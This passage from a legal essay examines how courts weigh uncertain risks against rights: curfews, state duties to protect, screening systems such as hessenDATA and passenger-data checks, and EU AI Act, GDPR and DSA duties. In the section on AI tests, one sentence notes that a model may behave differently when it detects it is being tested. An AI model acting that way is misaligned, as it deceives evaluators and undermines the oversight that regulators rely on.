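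The court said that a government may not simply resolve uncertainty against the people whose rights it limits. But because the danger was grave and knowledge was limited, it asked only whether parliament's forecast was "tenable" given what was known in April 2021. The court found that it was, because most infections occurred indoors and people who may not travel at night tend to hold fewer and shorter gatherings. Opponents wanted the authorities to enforce the existing rules first, but the court replied that this would have been no milder, since the police would have had to enter homes to check on private gatherings. It unanimously upheld the challenged rules, adding that extensive curfews are conceivable only in "situations involving extreme danger".

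The longer a measure stays in force, the less courts defer to the original forecast behind it if the legislature could have obtained better evidence in the meantime. The emergency brake expired after ten weeks, which helped the government because the interference was less serious and parliament had little time to learn more. A permanent curfew adopted on the same evidence would eventually have become unconstitutional unless the evidence improved.

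Time limits also have drawbacks. The emergency brake expired almost five months before the court ruled on it, so the people who obeyed it learned only afterwards whether it was lawful. A legislature can also keep renewing a temporary measure, in which case the expiry date protects people only if each renewal requires new evidence. And a measure can end because politicians fail to agree, whether or not it works, as happened with the EU's temporary permission for scanning private messages.

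### When danger gives people a claim

People in danger can also argue that the state violated their rights by doing too little. Stoyanova (2024) explains that duties to act rest on the idea that people would have been better protected if the state had acted. A court therefore has to imagine events that did not happen, just as it does when a state defends a preventive measure.

The leading case, *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), concerned a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil. *Police's Complete Immunity was Too Wide*, a summary of the case, reports that the police knew the teacher had been outside the boy's home three times in one week. Later that week he killed the boy's father and seriously wounded the boy. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified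 person's life from someone's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have averted it.

The law report *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) summarises the limits of the duty. The duty must not place an impossible burden on the authorities, and the police must respect due process when preventing crime. The family argued that officers should have searched the teacher's home or had him detained under mental health law. In the full judgment, *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, the court doubted that either step would have stopped him and found no violation of the right to life.

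A flag from the hypothetical scanner falls far short of this threshold. On the earlier figures, about one flag in 12,600 points to a future killer, and the flag does not identify a victim. But if the police learn that a user has named his former partner and the day he plans to kill her, they may well have a duty to act. *Osman* therefore strongly supports acting on specific information, but gives much weaker support to searching everyone's conversations for it. A supporter of scanning could rely on the words "ought to have known", but the limits on the duty make that argument difficult.

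In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the court extended the state's duty to a danger that has no single source and grows over decades. An association of more than 2,000 older women argued that weak Swiss climate policy exposed them to worsening heatwaves. The court ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, according to the press release *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

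Switzerland objected that its share of the world's emissions was small. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the applicants did not have to prove that the harm would not have occurred "but for" Switzerland's failure. It was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm. The court relied heavily on the IPCC's findings, which no government in the case disputed.

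The court examined whether Switzerland had set adequate emissions targets and met them, rather than estimating how many deaths its policy would cause. It gave Switzerland little discretion over the aim of cutting emissions but a great deal over the means. Switzerland had planned to cut emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020 but achieved only about 11%, and the law in force set no targets after 2024. This is a clever way to deal with an uncertain forecast because a judge can check whether a target was missed without modelling the climate, but it works only where governments have already agreed on a goal.

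Four women who had also sued as individuals lost because none had shown that heatwaves affected her severely enough. The court's summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, reports both outcomes. A danger can evidently be serious enough for an association to sue over even when no individual applicant can show enough exposure to it.

The court went further in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025). The press release *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping put Terra dei Fuochi* (2025) describes how criminal groups dumped and burned waste for years in a part of Campania where 2.9 million people live. The court unanimously found a violation of the right to life. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the court, explains that applicants did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. The remedies in *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) include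 a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. But the court refused to let associations sue as they had in the Swiss case, because it limited that rule to climate change.

A state may therefore act on weaker evidence than would oblige it to act. The German parliament needed only a tenable forecast, while the Osman family had to show a real and immediate risk that the police should have recognised. Between these two thresholds, a government may act but does not have to. A government that says human rights law forces it to monitor everybody is probably overstating its duty.

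### What AI tests can prove

Some of the AI harms that people fear most, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, have never happened. A person who sued a state for ignoring such a danger could cite *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but would have a weaker case than the Swiss association. Climate scientists had decades of measurements, and governments had agreed on targets. Forecasts about AI are far more contested, and no treaty sets a comparable goal against which a court could measure a government's failure. The Italian ruling also suggests that a digital rights group might not be allowed to sue.

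Governments that want to restrict AI, or to monitor its users, will often rely on tests of what models can do. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding whether a test is informative enough for a regulator to require. The test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, measure something closely tied to the risk, and meet scientific standards of measurement. A court could use the same criteria to decide how much weight to give a test result.

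A good test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous under stated conditions. If a model breaks into a realistic simulated company network, nobody can reasonably call the ability hypothetical. But a court that has to balance a restriction against a right needs to know how much harm the restriction would prevent, and this depends on much more than ability:

Harm prevented = N × (p₁ − p₀) × s × e

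N is the number of people who would try to cause harm. Their chance of success is p₁ with the model and p₀ without it. Each success causes harm s, and the restriction would prevent a share e of the harm the model adds. Suppose 100 people try, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 5%, each success injures 50 people, and the restriction prevents half of the added harm.

| Assumption | Calculation | Injuries prevented |
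|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 × 0.04 × 50 × 0.5 | 100 |
| Only 10 people try | 10 × 0.04 × 50 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Another model already gives them a 4% chance | 100 × 0.01 × 50 × 0.5 | 25 |
| Most people get round the restriction (e = 0.1) | 100 × 0.04 × 50 × 0.1 | 20 |

The model's measured ability, p₁, is 5% in every row. Researchers can estimate p₁ − p₀ by giving the model to some volunteers and withholding it from others. They cannot learn from any test of the model how many people want to hurt others.

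Reassuring test results have limits too. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time would pass such a test about one time in 20. With ten million dangerous requests a year, that would mean up to 100,000 harmful answers. Real users may also find better tricks than the testers did, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

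Mougan and colleagues argue that precaution is a strong reason to continue their sequence of tests until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate. When no estimate exists, they suggest starting from early indicators such as a model's training data and how many users it is likely to have. This approach is reasonable when it requires only a developer's time and money. It would be a poor argument for reading private conversations, because a model's training data and popularity are not evidence against any individual user.

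Developers hold most of the evidence from tests of AI models, and a test score is hard to challenge without details of the test. In environmental cases, the European Court of Human Rights relaxes the burden of proof for applicants when only the government has the relevant information. A court could take the same approach to AI and refuse to rely on a test unless the government discloses how the testers ran it, which safeguards were switched off and what the model failed to do.

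The German curfew ruling suggests how a legislature could act while the evidence is thin. It could permit the scanner for six months and require the company to collect data that would otherwise be missing if the scanner succeeded. Staff could send invented threats through the scanner to measure how many it misses, and record what investigators found after each flag. Parliament would then have real error rates when it voted on renewal. It would still not know how many deaths the scanner had prevented, and it would need to have the measurements repeated often, because the error rates may not hold for a newer model.

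## Court rulings on software that screens whole populations

European courts have ruled on several software systems that, like the hypothetical scanner, search data about many harmless people to find a few dangerous ones. The two most detailed judgments concern a police data platform in Germany and the screening of air passengers across the EU.

### Police data analysis in Germany

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The platform links police databases that officers previously had to search separately. Hesse's government argued that police were missing warning signs because information was spread across these databases, as the murders committed across Germany by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, had shown. Hesse passed a law authorising the platform in 2018. Hamburg passed a very similar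 law in 2019 but had not yet used it when both laws came before the Federal Constitutional Court.

About 2,100 people had access to hessenDATA, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these, the police were trying to avert a danger. In the other 12,000, they were trying to prevent serious crimes and did not have to show that a particular danger existed. The court reviewed only this second, precautionary power.

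In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that finding signs of serious crime in police files was a legitimate aim and that the platform was suitable for it. The court held in one sentence that the platform was also necessary, because no milder method would produce the same information equally well. The outcome therefore depended on balancing.

The right at stake was informational self-determination, a person's right to control what others do with data about her. The court found two interferences with this right, one of which was the reuse of old data. For example, a witness to a car accident gives the police her name so that they can deal with the accident, and German law limits what else they may do with her name. If the police obtained data by intrusive means, the court asks whether they could lawfully collect it again, by similar means, for the new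 purpose.

The other interference came from the new knowledge the software produces. By linking records, it can come close to building a full profile of a person, which no officer could do by reading files. The platform was meant to remove the limits that staff time placed on this work. The court observed that the rules on reuse date from a time when people did most of the work by hand, so those limits also protected privacy.

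The severity of this second interference depends on how the legislature designs the power. The court discussed the factors at length, and the main ones are these:

| Factor | Milder | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Type and amount of data | A few named police files | Unlimited data, including phone records, biometric data or social media |
| Openness of the search | An officer enters a name or detail from a known case | Software looks for unusual patterns without any lead |
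| Result | A map of dangerous places | A score for how dangerous a person is |
| Error | Few errors, with a way to find and correct them | Many errors and no safeguards |
| Discrimination | Checks on data quality and bias | Results that disadvantage people by origin or religion, for example |
| Difficulty of checking the software | Simple matching that anyone can retrace | Complex or self-learning systems |
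| Uninvolved people | Only suspects and their close contacts | Witnesses and victims, who may then face investigation |

Secrecy also makes an interference more severe, because people cannot challenge a search they do not know about. But the court considers a search of many people's data less severe if the software finishes within seconds and the police do nothing about those who do not match.

The two laws did badly on nearly every factor. They set almost no limits on the data or the methods, and their wording allowed self-learning systems and danger scores. Hesse's platform automatically took in the police's case files, which include witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in accidents. At the hearing, the state's interior ministry said nobody in these files was "uninvolved", because appearing in a file made a person involved, a view that would make people proper subjects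 of crime prevention just for reporting a crime.

Both governments replied that the police did not use these powers in full, and could not with current technology. The court judged the laws by what they permitted. This seems right. A power that is harmless only because the technology is poor will become harmful as the technology improves, and software improves much faster than legislatures amend statutes.

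### How severity sets the threshold

An intervention threshold is the degree of suspicion or danger required before an authority may act on a person. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a more intrusive tool calls for a higher threshold.

| Severity of the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
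| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of an especially important interest |
| No more revealing than slow work by hand, or about places only | Compliance with the ordinary rules on reusing data |

A danger is identifiable if specific facts show what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. The police need not know exactly how events will unfold, but general experience of crime is not enough.

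If the police use software only to map where car thefts cluster, so that they can send patrols there, the ordinary rules may be sufficient. They may use even a powerful tool if specific facts indicate that a particular man is planning to bomb a station within weeks. But the court would not allow them to search everyone's records for people who resemble past bombers, because there is no identifiable danger and the open-ended search makes the interference serious.

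This scale resembles Alexy's epistemic law, which requires more certainty as the interference grows. But the court treated importance and evidence as separate conditions, whereas the weight formula multiplies them. A serious interference requires both an especially important interest and an identifiable danger, so a government cannot make up for missing facts by describing a worse catastrophe. For less serious interferences, one of the two is enough.

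The precautionary powers failed because they allowed serious interferences without requiring an identifiable danger. Hesse's police said they searched only after someone had probably committed a serious crime and they expected similar ones. The court thought this practice could be a starting point for a narrower law, but the statute did not require it. The police also assumed, without examining the particular case, that some types of crime always continue.

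The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void and let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under certain conditions. Officers had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state, and explain each search in writing. They could not use data from bugged homes, hacked devices or intercepted calls. The ruling did not affect the power to search in response to a danger, which accounted for the other 2,000 cases.

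The judgment leaves legislatures a choice. They can authorise a powerful tool but make the police wait for an identifiable danger before using it, or they can allow earlier use of a weaker tool. If they allow earlier use, the statute itself must limit the data and the methods and expressly exclude self-learning systems. The judgment is much less clear about tools that fall between these two. The court did not explain how to rank a very open search of a small database against a narrow search of a huge one, so a legislature that wants something in between will have to guess which conditions apply.

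### Screening air passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to give each member state's passenger information unit, a government office, the booking data of everyone who flies between that state and a country outside the EU. The data, called passenger name records (PNR), include names, routes, contact details, payment and baggage. Before each flight, the unit's software compares the records with databases and with fixed criteria that may suggest terrorism or serious crime. Staff check every match before deciding whether to pass it to the police.

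The Belgian human rights association Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU court described the system as a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime and said the interference was undeniably serious. But it found that the system left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because the data covered only air travel and the directive banned the processing of sensitive details such as religion or health.

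The judgment contains a rare official error rate for a screening system in actual use. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the automated matches found that at least five out of six people flagged had been wrongly identified. That error rate is lower than the invented scanner's, where more than 99 flags in 100 were false, but it still means that the system was wrong about most of the people it flagged.

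The figure covers only people whom the software matched, so it does not show what share of all passengers had to undergo a check or how many dangerous people the software missed. The sixth person was not necessarily a criminal either, because a match that survived the staff's review meant only that the authorities had reason to look further.

The court held that these errors limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, since screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But it added that suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog about constitutional law, criticizes the court for not saying how many false positives would be too many. A single limit would be hard to defend, because an error that takes up a few minutes of an official's time is not comparable to one that leads to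 an arrest. But the court could have said what error rate it would tolerate for each consequence.

At the necessity step, the court accepted screening every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries, because dangerous travellers could avoid a system that exempted certain groups or regions. The court upheld the directive as a whole, but only by reading many of its provisions narrowly.

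| Subject | The directive's wording | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Terrorism, and listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Only terrorism and truly serious crime with an objective link to air travel |
| Flights within the EU | States may include all of them | All of them only during a genuine terrorist threat and for a limited time, otherwise selected routes or airports |
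| Databases | "Relevant databases" | Only official lists of wanted or flagged people and objects |
| Storage | Five years for everyone | Six months, unless objective evidence connects the passenger to a risk |
| Later access by the police | Outside approval needed only after six months | Approval by a court or independent body from the start, except in urgent cases |

The court limited how long states can store passenger data, even though the directive plainly said five years. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may keep everyone's data for the first six months, but after that they need evidence about the particular passenger.

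The court also required the staff who check the software's matches to follow clear written criteria, keep records and reject matches that seem discriminatory. The screening criteria must include circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. If the authorities decide against a passenger, she must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, so that she can decide whether to sue. The judge in her case must be able to examine the criteria themselves, and she must be able to as well unless state security is at stake.

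### Why the court excluded self-learning systems

The directive requires passenger information units to use "pre-determined" criteria. The Court of Justice concluded that the units may not use machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If such a system detected that passengers who paid in cash and changed their seats were more likely to be smugglers, it could start flagging them before any official had approved the rule.

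This first argument depends on one word in the directive, so a legislature could avoid it by choosing different wording. The court's other two arguments apply more widely. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official who is supposed to check the match has no basis for doing so. The passenger also cannot effectively challenge the result in court, especially if she suspects discrimination, which could deprive her of her right to a judicial remedy under the EU Charter.

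The three arguments lead to different results for a system that learns from past data and then stays fixed until its developers release a new version. Its criteria do not change by themselves, so officials can argue that they are pre-determined. But a large neural network may be as hard to understand when fixed as when still learning. A court that took the second and third arguments seriously would probably exclude it too, unless the software produced reasons that an official could verify.

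The German court was less categorical eight months later. It cited the EU judgment and shared the EU court's worry about systems that nobody can scrutinise, but it held that the police may use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards protect the people affected. It required legislatures to exclude such systems only where the law lets the police act before there is an identifiable danger.

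### Phone and internet records

The Court of Justice has spent longer on the storage of communications records than on any other kind of mass surveillance. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's contacts and whereabouts (traffic and location data) for between six months and two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that member states could not order this general storage under their own laws either, even to fight serious crime.

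Governments objected that they could not know in advance whose records they would need. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court made an exception for states facing a genuine threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable. They may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. The court distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of serious crime, because treating a permanent risk the same way would justify permanent storage. It also let states require the general storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to fight serious crime.

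A second case brought by the same French digital rights group, La Quadrature du Net, concerned much less serious offences. Copyright holders in France collect the IP addresses of people who share pirated films or music. A public authority then asks internet providers for the subscribers' names and sends warnings, which can lead to prosecution if the person continues. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the Court of Justice allowed this on several conditions:

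- Providers must keep names, IP addresses and other records strictly separate, so that nobody can combine them into a profile.
- Officials may use the data only to identify the suspect, and may not follow what she does online.
- If a person is caught repeatedly, a court or independent body must give approval before officials link her name to the titles she shared. Software alone may not make that decision.
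- An independent body must regularly test the system's security and how reliably it detects offences.

The third condition exists because a list of films can reveal a lot about someone's politics or sexuality. The court's press release, *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), gives the broader rule that states may order the general storage of IP addresses to fight crime of any kind, as long as the storage cannot reveal precise details of people's private lives. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* calls this a partial departure from the court's strict approach.

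The court's reasoning resembles the German scale, since only serious aims can justify serious interferences, while fighting ordinary crime can justify mild ones. The weakness of such a scale is that a government can face a lower threshold by persuading the court that an interference is mild. In 2024, that argument depended on technical separation inside the providers' systems, which subscribers cannot inspect.

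### Welfare data, faces and encrypted messages

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine data from several public bodies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, in a case brought by a coalition that included the Dutch campaign group Privacy First, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law gave people too little protection against a model nobody outside the government could check. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not verify its claim that the software was simple. They also worried about discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The court did not forbid risk scoring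 as such.

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) concerned cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after walking past them in Cardiff. The police scanned an estimated 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, and the software almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. The English Court of Appeal found the scheme unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The police had also never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

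However, Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should have counted the effect on everyone whose face the cameras scanned. The judges replied that a negligible effect on one person does not count for more because many others experience it too. This conflicts with the German court's view that an interference is more severe when it affects more people. The English view is difficult to accept, because a society where the police can scan everyone differs from one where they can scan only a few people, even if each scan is equally brief.

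In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with a demand that went further than any of these. Russian law required messaging services to keep the content of all messages for six months and records of them for a year, and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt the messages. In July 2017, the Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. The six had switched on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo. Telegram refused and said it could comply only by creating a weakness that would affect all its users, and a Russian court fined the company.

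Anton Podchasov was one of 35 people who challenged the order to decrypt six people's messages. The court found that Russia had violated the right to private life, because the storage was extremely broad, the safeguards against abuse were inadequate and the duty to decrypt was disproportionate. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) took this to mean that a state cannot justify weakening every citizen's encryption. Although the order named only six people, it was still disproportionate because the method would have exposed everyone. This argument would be much weaker if engineers found a way to read one suspect's messages without making anyone else's less secure.

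### Number-plate cameras after seven years

Since 2019, the Dutch police have stored the number plates and locations of millions of cars for four weeks, so that investigators can search the records later. Privacy First sued the state in 2021. On 29 September 2026, the Hague Court of Appeal published an interim ruling, which the group describes in *Hof Den Haag betwijfelt rechtmatigheid ANPR-cameratoezicht* (2026).

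According to Privacy First, the court found that the state had not yet shown that the cameras were necessary. The government relied on the law's explanatory memorandum, which contained only what ministers expected before the cameras came into use. In later reports, the government said that the data had been decisive in "some cases" but gave too few numbers, and the court called the government's examples mainly anecdotal.

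The court did not end the scheme. It put seven questions to the government, including these:

- How often have investigators used the data, and in what kinds of case?
- In how many cases did the data make an independent or substantial contribution?
- How often did they need records that were more than seven, ten or fourteen days old?
- Would a milder scheme, with longer storage only for certain places or crimes, be much less useful?

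These questions make the necessity step more concrete. If nearly all useful searches concern the previous week, the state will find it hard to defend the other three weeks. The Dutch government has also had seven years to collect evidence, whereas the German parliament had to rely on a forecast when it imposed the pandemic curfew.

The court has already found two defects. A public prosecutor authorises searches of the data, but prosecutors take part in the investigation and so are not independent enough. No independent authority reviews where the police put the cameras, which largely determines how much data the police collect.

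### Whether conditions restrain surveillance or legitimise it

In most of these rulings, the judges criticise a system and then explain how the state could run it lawfully. Even when they strike a law down, as in Germany, they usually leave room for a narrower version. The main exceptions are measures that no condition could make lawful. One is weakening everyone's encryption, because a government cannot confine the weakness to six suspects in the way it can limit who searches a database, for what reason and for how long. Another is general access to the content of communications, which the Court of Justice rejected in *Schrems*.

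Critics think this approach helps surveillance spread. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi regretted that the court had let the passenger data directive stand. La Quadrature du Net went further in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), calling the copyright judgment a "major U-turn". It argued that governments had deliberately ignored the court's earlier rulings on data retention for a decade and had now won. In its view, police can obtain the identities behind IP addresses automatically, for petty offences and without prior review.

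The last point is only partly right, because the court did require prior review for people caught repeatedly. But the direction of the case law supports the critics. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a law that stored everyone's records to fight serious crime, and in 2024 it allowed the general storage of one type of record to catch people who share films. Each exception was reasonable on its own, but governments could use it to argue for the next.

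Defenders of the court answer that its conditions change what states can do. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who campaigned against mass surveillance, welcomed the passenger judgment as protection against general suspicion. His press release, *Court ruling on passenger data*, cited the end of years-long storage and the ban on black-box algorithms. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* makes a similar point in its title, and notes that the judgment seems to require states to notify passengers of positive matches. A simple annulment might have achieved less, because governments could have passed a new law with few safeguards and defended it for several more years.

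This reply is persuasive only if states obey the conditions, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to the German judgment, Hesse and Hamburg already had laws requiring the police to label data by origin, to prevent misuse of material from bugged homes or intercepted calls. Everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling it. But the staff who check passenger matches reject at least five out of six, which suggests that human review can be more than a formality.

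Conditions are most likely to work when they let an outsider discover a failure, for example through regular independent tests of a system or a judge's demand for figures on its use. A rule that officers must have a good reason for each search is much weaker if nobody else sees the reasons.

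## How EU law makes companies weigh risks against rights

In all these cases a government had ordered or run the system, so people could invoke their constitutional rights against the government. Those rights seldom bind a private company directly, but *Egenberger* (2018) was an exception. Vera Egenberger had applied for a post with a German Protestant welfare body that wanted a church member, and it did not invite her to an interview. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely directly on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in her claim against the employer.

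To protect their privacy and freedom of expression, people mostly depend on legislation, or on judges who interpret ordinary law in light of those rights. Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted contract law this way in 2021. It held that Facebook may prohibit some lawful speech, but that its terms were invalid because they did not promise users notice, reasons and a chance to respond.

EU digital legislation fills much of this gap by imposing duties directly on companies. The legislature settles some conflicts itself, for example by banning a practice, and leaves companies to weigh the rest. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, differ in what they leave to companies.

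### Bans and their exceptions

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices however useful they might be in a particular case. An employer may not use software that infers its employees' emotions, even if it can show that the software raises productivity. Violating the ban carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These bans come close to absolute limits. Many have exceptions, but a company cannot add its own. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim or prevent an imminent attack, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority. Gasiola and colleagues see such exceptions as the result of balancing that the legislature has already done.

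Some bans still require a company to estimate how likely its product is to cause harm. Software that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, outlaws AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble covers much of the proportionality test, but does not discuss whether a milder rule would have worked. In it, Parliament and the Council accept that the bans limit freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that they protect other people's rights, respect the essence of both freedoms and are "closely tailored". EDRi's *AI Omnibus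 analysis* (2026) calls the new bans rushed and points out that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

The bans also leave part of the balancing to companies. An image generator built for other purposes is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. The legislature has decided that the people depicted deserve protection, but the provider still has to decide how strict its filter should be, knowing that a very strict one will also block lawful nude art.

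### High-risk systems and acceptable risk

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in one of two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and migration. The provider, which develops the system, has most of the duties, and the deployer, which uses it, has some.

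A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only detects duplicate files. The provider has to document this conclusion and register the system, but doesn't need anyone's approval. Providers can't do this for systems that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants stays high-risk.

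Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use:

1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It estimates those risks for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revises the estimates as data from actual use come in.
3. It removes or reduces the risks through design as far as is technically feasible.
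4. It adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The AI Act does not say how much risk is acceptable. Under Article 9, a provider must satisfy itself that the remaining risk is low enough, and may later have to convince an inspector. The proportionality test instead requires a state to justify an interference with a right to the person affected.

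Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this arrangement to the rules against money laundering, under which banks run their own controls and supervisors check the files. An environmental impact assessment, by contrast, requires a public decision before a project begins. The blog argues that the AI Act duties that constrain companies most are the ones an auditor can check. This seems right, since an inspector can easily see whether a provider has a risk plan but will find it much harder to tell whether the plan is fair to a rejected applicant.

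### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

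Systemic risks are risks to society at large. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* notes that the AI Act and the DSA define them broadly enough to include harm to elections, public health and "society as a whole". Ebers doubts that anyone can measure such risks as the AI Act's definition of risk assumes. He also considers the Act's computing threshold arbitrary, because smaller models can be just as dangerous. He reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold.

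A provider can reduce systemic risk by monitoring its users or refusing their requests, but both can interfere with rights. Article 55 does not expressly require the provider to consider those side effects.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

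| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including Articles 9 and 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

So a provider of hiring software does not yet have to comply with Article 9. The bans already apply, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, in practice, a member state can start enforcement only once it has set up its market surveillance authority, the body that polices the Act.

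The delay will last longer for older products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies of it. If the system is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to launch systems before December 2027.

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The right formally began to apply in August 2026, but it probably has little effect before December 2027 because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

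### The GDPR and the Digital Services Act

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data even if the risk is negligible. People have the right to see and correct their data and to object to its use. They also have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

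Other GDPR duties depend on risk. A company that loses data must tell the authority unless harm is unlikely, but it must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. Article 35 requires the assessment to cover the risks to people and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the risk stays high despite safeguards, the company must consult the authority before it starts processing. Liebermann (2026), in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, reports that the EU's data protection authorities proposed a standard form for these assessments in April 2026.

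The DSA requires both individual and collective balancing. Article 14(4) requires online intermediaries, such as hosting services and social networks, to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Suppose a social network's software removes a patient's photograph of her breast cancer scar under a rule against nudity. The network has to consider her freedom of expression as well as the purpose of the rule, and an age label might be enough to serve that purpose. She is entitled to reasons for the removal and can take the case to an outside dispute body.

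Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, and take reasonable and proportionate measures against them. Independent auditors check the assessments and measures. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values at stake as vaguely defined and contestable. For example, platforms might disagree about whether a heated election debate threatens civic discourse or is part of it.

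But under Article 35 of the DSA, platforms must pay particular attention to how the measures they take against risks affect fundamental rights. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such requirement. This difference matters less for AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms, because under the Omnibus, supervision of such systems starts from the DSA's assessments.

| Law | What the legislature has settled | What the company weighs | What an affected person can do |
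|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Banned practices and the high-risk list | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Complain to an authority, or ask for an explanation of some decisions |
| GDPR | Individual rights and permitted grounds for using data | Safeguards, and its own interests against the person's | Use her rights, complain to an authority or sue |
| DSA | Duties to give reasons and handle complaints | How to enforce its terms and reduce systemic risks | Challenge the platform's decision |

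### A hiring system under Article 27

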